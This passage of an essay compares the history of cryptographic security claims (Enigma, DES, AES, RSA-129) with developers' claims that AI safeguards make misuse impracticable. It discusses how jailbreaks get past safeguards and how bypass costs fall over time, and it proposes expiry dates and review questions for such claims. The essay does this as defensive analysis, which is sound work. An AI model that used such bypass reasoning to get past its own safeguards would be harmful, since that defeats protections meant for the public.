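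These counts don't mean that 94% of AI safeguards would fall, because the researchers did not pick the 34 defences at random. In 2020 they chose defences partly to illustrate different kinds of mistake. Most of the defences were also single components from academic papers, whereas a company running a commercial model can also ban accounts, use several filters and have people study the logs. The two defences that survived in 2018 both relied on training the classifier on attacks. The claim for the better known one covered only changes up to a stated size, and it held up.

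### Claims that held

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES in 2001, protects a large share of the world's digital traffic, and nobody has publicly found a practical way to break the cipher. After 25 years of study, the best published attack on the full version with 128-bit keys is only about four times faster than trying every key. Attackers have stolen keys by exploiting flaws in badly built products that use AES, rather than weaknesses in the cipher.

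Histories of security contain little about systems whose security held, because there was no incident to describe. Suppose that 10 of 100 security claims prove false, and that writers later describe 80% of the failures but only 5% of the successes. A reader will find eight failures and four or five successes, and may conclude that nearly two thirds of such claims fail when only a tenth do.

Britain's cipher machine, Typex, was one of the successes of the codebreaking war, although it worked on similar principles to Enigma. The Germans captured several at Dunkirk without their rotors, and their army's codebreakers had largely given up on breaking it by the autumn of 1941. Meyer reports that German analysts later excused this failure by arguing that Enigma was unbreakable too. Germany's mistake about Enigma may therefore have helped to protect Typex. A safeguard can also hold for a time because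 attackers overestimate it, but that would be a weak argument in a safety case.

A cipher that the German Foreign Office introduced in 1923 and regarded as unbreakable is harder to classify. Weierud and Zabell note that the Allies began to exploit it only at the start of 1945. The claim was false because the cipher's supposedly random numbers came from a machine and followed a pattern, but Britain's codebreakers had also believed it until American colleagues attacked the system in 1944. For two decades, the cipher had protected messages that mattered for only a month or a year.

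Some warnings have also proved false. Critics of DES suspected that the NSA had planted a secret weakness in it. Around 1990, researchers published a powerful new kind of attack and found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM later revealed that its designers had known of the attack in the 1970s and had protected the cipher against it. In 2002, two cryptographers proposed an attack that seemed to threaten AES, but later analysis showed that it did not work as they had hoped. Analysts can also overrate attackers. Aum Shinrikyo failed to make biological weapons even though it had the money and the will.

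Past failures justify checking a claim carefully, but not assuming that it is false. Although some of the ciphers used since 1945 proved insecure, rejecting all of them would have meant doing without online banking.

### How cryptographers improved their claims

The process that produced AES was almost the opposite of the German reviews of Enigma. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for designs from around the world. It received 15 acceptable ones and published them all. The rival teams were best placed to find weaknesses, and each would gain if another team's cipher was broken. They and others attacked the designs for a little over two years before the institute chose a Belgian entry in October 2000. Surviving those attacks is much better evidence of security than a favourable review of Enigma by people whose employer already owned 30,000 of the machines, though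 it is not proof.

Cryptographers also began to write down what their estimates assumed. Lenstra, who was on the team that factored RSA-129, and Verheul did this in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001). They started from the premise that DES was adequate until 1982, then assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, that attackers' budgets double every ten years, and that factoring methods improve at a steady rate. A reader who thinks one of these assumptions is too optimistic can change it and recalculate. Rivest's 1977 estimate included the speed of the computer but not improvements in factoring methods.

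A third improvement was to leave a margin. AES keys have at least 128 bits, so there are at least 2⁷² times as many possible keys as for DES. A machine a billion times faster than the one that broke DES in 1998 would need about 120 billion years to try every 128-bit key. If computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, each extra bit adds 18 months of protection, and 72 extra bits add 108 years. The trend is unlikely to continue that long, but the margin is meant to absorb surprises, such as a new method that is a million times faster, which would use up only 20 bits.

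Finally, standards bodies put dates on their claims. In its guidance on key management, the US institute accepts keys with a strength of 112 bits until the end of 2030 and asks for at least 128 bits after that. In 2024 it proposed to disallow RSA after 2035, because a large quantum computer could break it at any practical key length. No such computer exists yet, but the institute set the date early because replacing a cipher everywhere takes many years, and because someone can record an encrypted message today and read it once the computer exists.

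### Put an expiry date on an AI claim

An AI developer can borrow the dates more easily than the margins. Suppose that a bypass costs *C* today, that the adversary has a budget of *B*, and that the cost halves every *h* months as attackers learn. The bypass comes within the adversary's means after

*h* × log₂(*C* / *B*)

months. With invented figures of $40,000 for the bypass, $5,000 for the budget and four months for each halving, the answer is 4 × log₂ 8 = 12 months. A developer that made a claim on this basis should let it lapse after a year at the latest, and preferably sooner, because it doesn't know *h*.

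The formula describes a safeguard that stays the same, such as the refusal training in an open-weight model. A developer that keeps improving its safeguards may raise *C* instead, as some did between 2024 and 2025, but its old test results then no longer describe the current system, which is another reason for a date. The formula also describes a gradual decline, while real bypass costs can drop within hours when somebody posts a working jailbreak. The date is therefore the latest point to which the claim should last.

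The Y-12 case suggests a shorter expiry period for a different part of the claim. A developer could state that its filters are running and correctly configured, and let that statement expire each week unless an automatic check has confirmed it by sending test requests through an ordinary account. The check costs very little, and an outsider could run it.

### Questions for a claim about AI

Each of the errors above suggests something to ask a developer that calls misuse impracticable.

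- *Does the number measure the route that an attacker would take?* The size of Enigma's key space was correct and almost irrelevant. A refusal rate, or the failure of 1,500 recycled jailbreaks, may be equally beside the point for an attacker who invents a new one.
- *What does the estimate assume about methods nobody has thought of yet?* Rivest allowed for an extraordinary computer and for no progress in mathematics. A developer whose estimate rests on hours of expert work should say what happens to it if software does the work instead.
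- *Whose budget is it, and when did anyone last check the price?* The answer for DES ranged from seconds to decades. A developer that says "well-resourced actors" without a figure has not answered.
- *Could the attacker get the expensive part for nothing?* Volunteers donated the computing that read the RSA-129 message. Hobbyists may do the same for jailbreaks.
- *Who has confirmed that the safeguard is working today?* The managers of Y-12 could have produced an impressive list of equipment.
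- *Did the testers design new attacks for this defence, and what did they do when those failed?* Inventors of defences have tended to stop too early.
- *What report would make the developer change its mind?* The Germans explained away captured decrypts, prisoners' statements and an agent's warning. A developer should decide beforehand what it will do about a credible report that lacks a method.
- *What does the reviewer lose by finding a fault?* Frowein, who had no part in the design, found in six months what years of official reassurance had missed.

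A developer doesn't need a perfect answer to every question. The second question has no good answer, because nobody can list the ideas that others will have. But a reader can reasonably expect the claim to allow for such ideas, through a margin, an early expiry date or a second line of defence. A reader should also put the questions to critics. Somebody who says that a safeguard is worthless because an expert broke it should specify the adversary and the resources needed to break the safeguard, just as the developer should.

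### Where the comparison breaks down

In some respects AI developers are better placed than the people who defended Enigma. The Germans could not see the Allies reading their messages, and the Allies took great care to hide it. A jailbreaker has to use the developer's service, which keeps a record, and many jailbreakers announce their successes. The developer can then respond within hours, whereas changing Enigma meant sending new parts or instructions to thousands of units during a war. Developers lose this advantage if the attacker has the model's weights.

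Breaking a safeguard also gets an attacker less far than breaking a cipher. A codebreaker who finds the key can read the message, and usually every other message that used the same key. Somebody who gets a forbidden answer from a model still has to act on it, and may lack the materials or the skill. An eavesdropper can store an enciphered message for 20 years and read it when finding the key becomes feasible, so a cipher has to stay unbroken for as long as the message must stay secret. A refused request leaves nothing to decipher later. The attacker can only ask again, by which time the safeguards may be better, or he may be able to get the answer from an open-weight model.

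AI developers are worse off than cryptographers in other respects, which matter more to how much confidence a claim deserves. Cryptographers can add a margin of 72 bits by using a longer key, which barely slows honest users but enormously multiplies the attacker's work. Nobody has found anything similar for AI. Stricter filters refuse more requests from students and programmers, and may add only a little to the attacker's work. A developer that wanted the equivalent of AES's margin would have to refuse nearly everything.

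A cipher's task is also exactly defined, because a message is either readable without the key or it isn't. Hundreds of researchers could therefore work on the same problem for decades and compare their results. RSA-129, for example, was a public target for 17 years. A safeguard has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that may use the same words, and experts disagree about where the line falls. The model behind it changes every few months, and the first version of Fable 5's safeguards lasted three weeks, so the research starts again before it has had time to mature.
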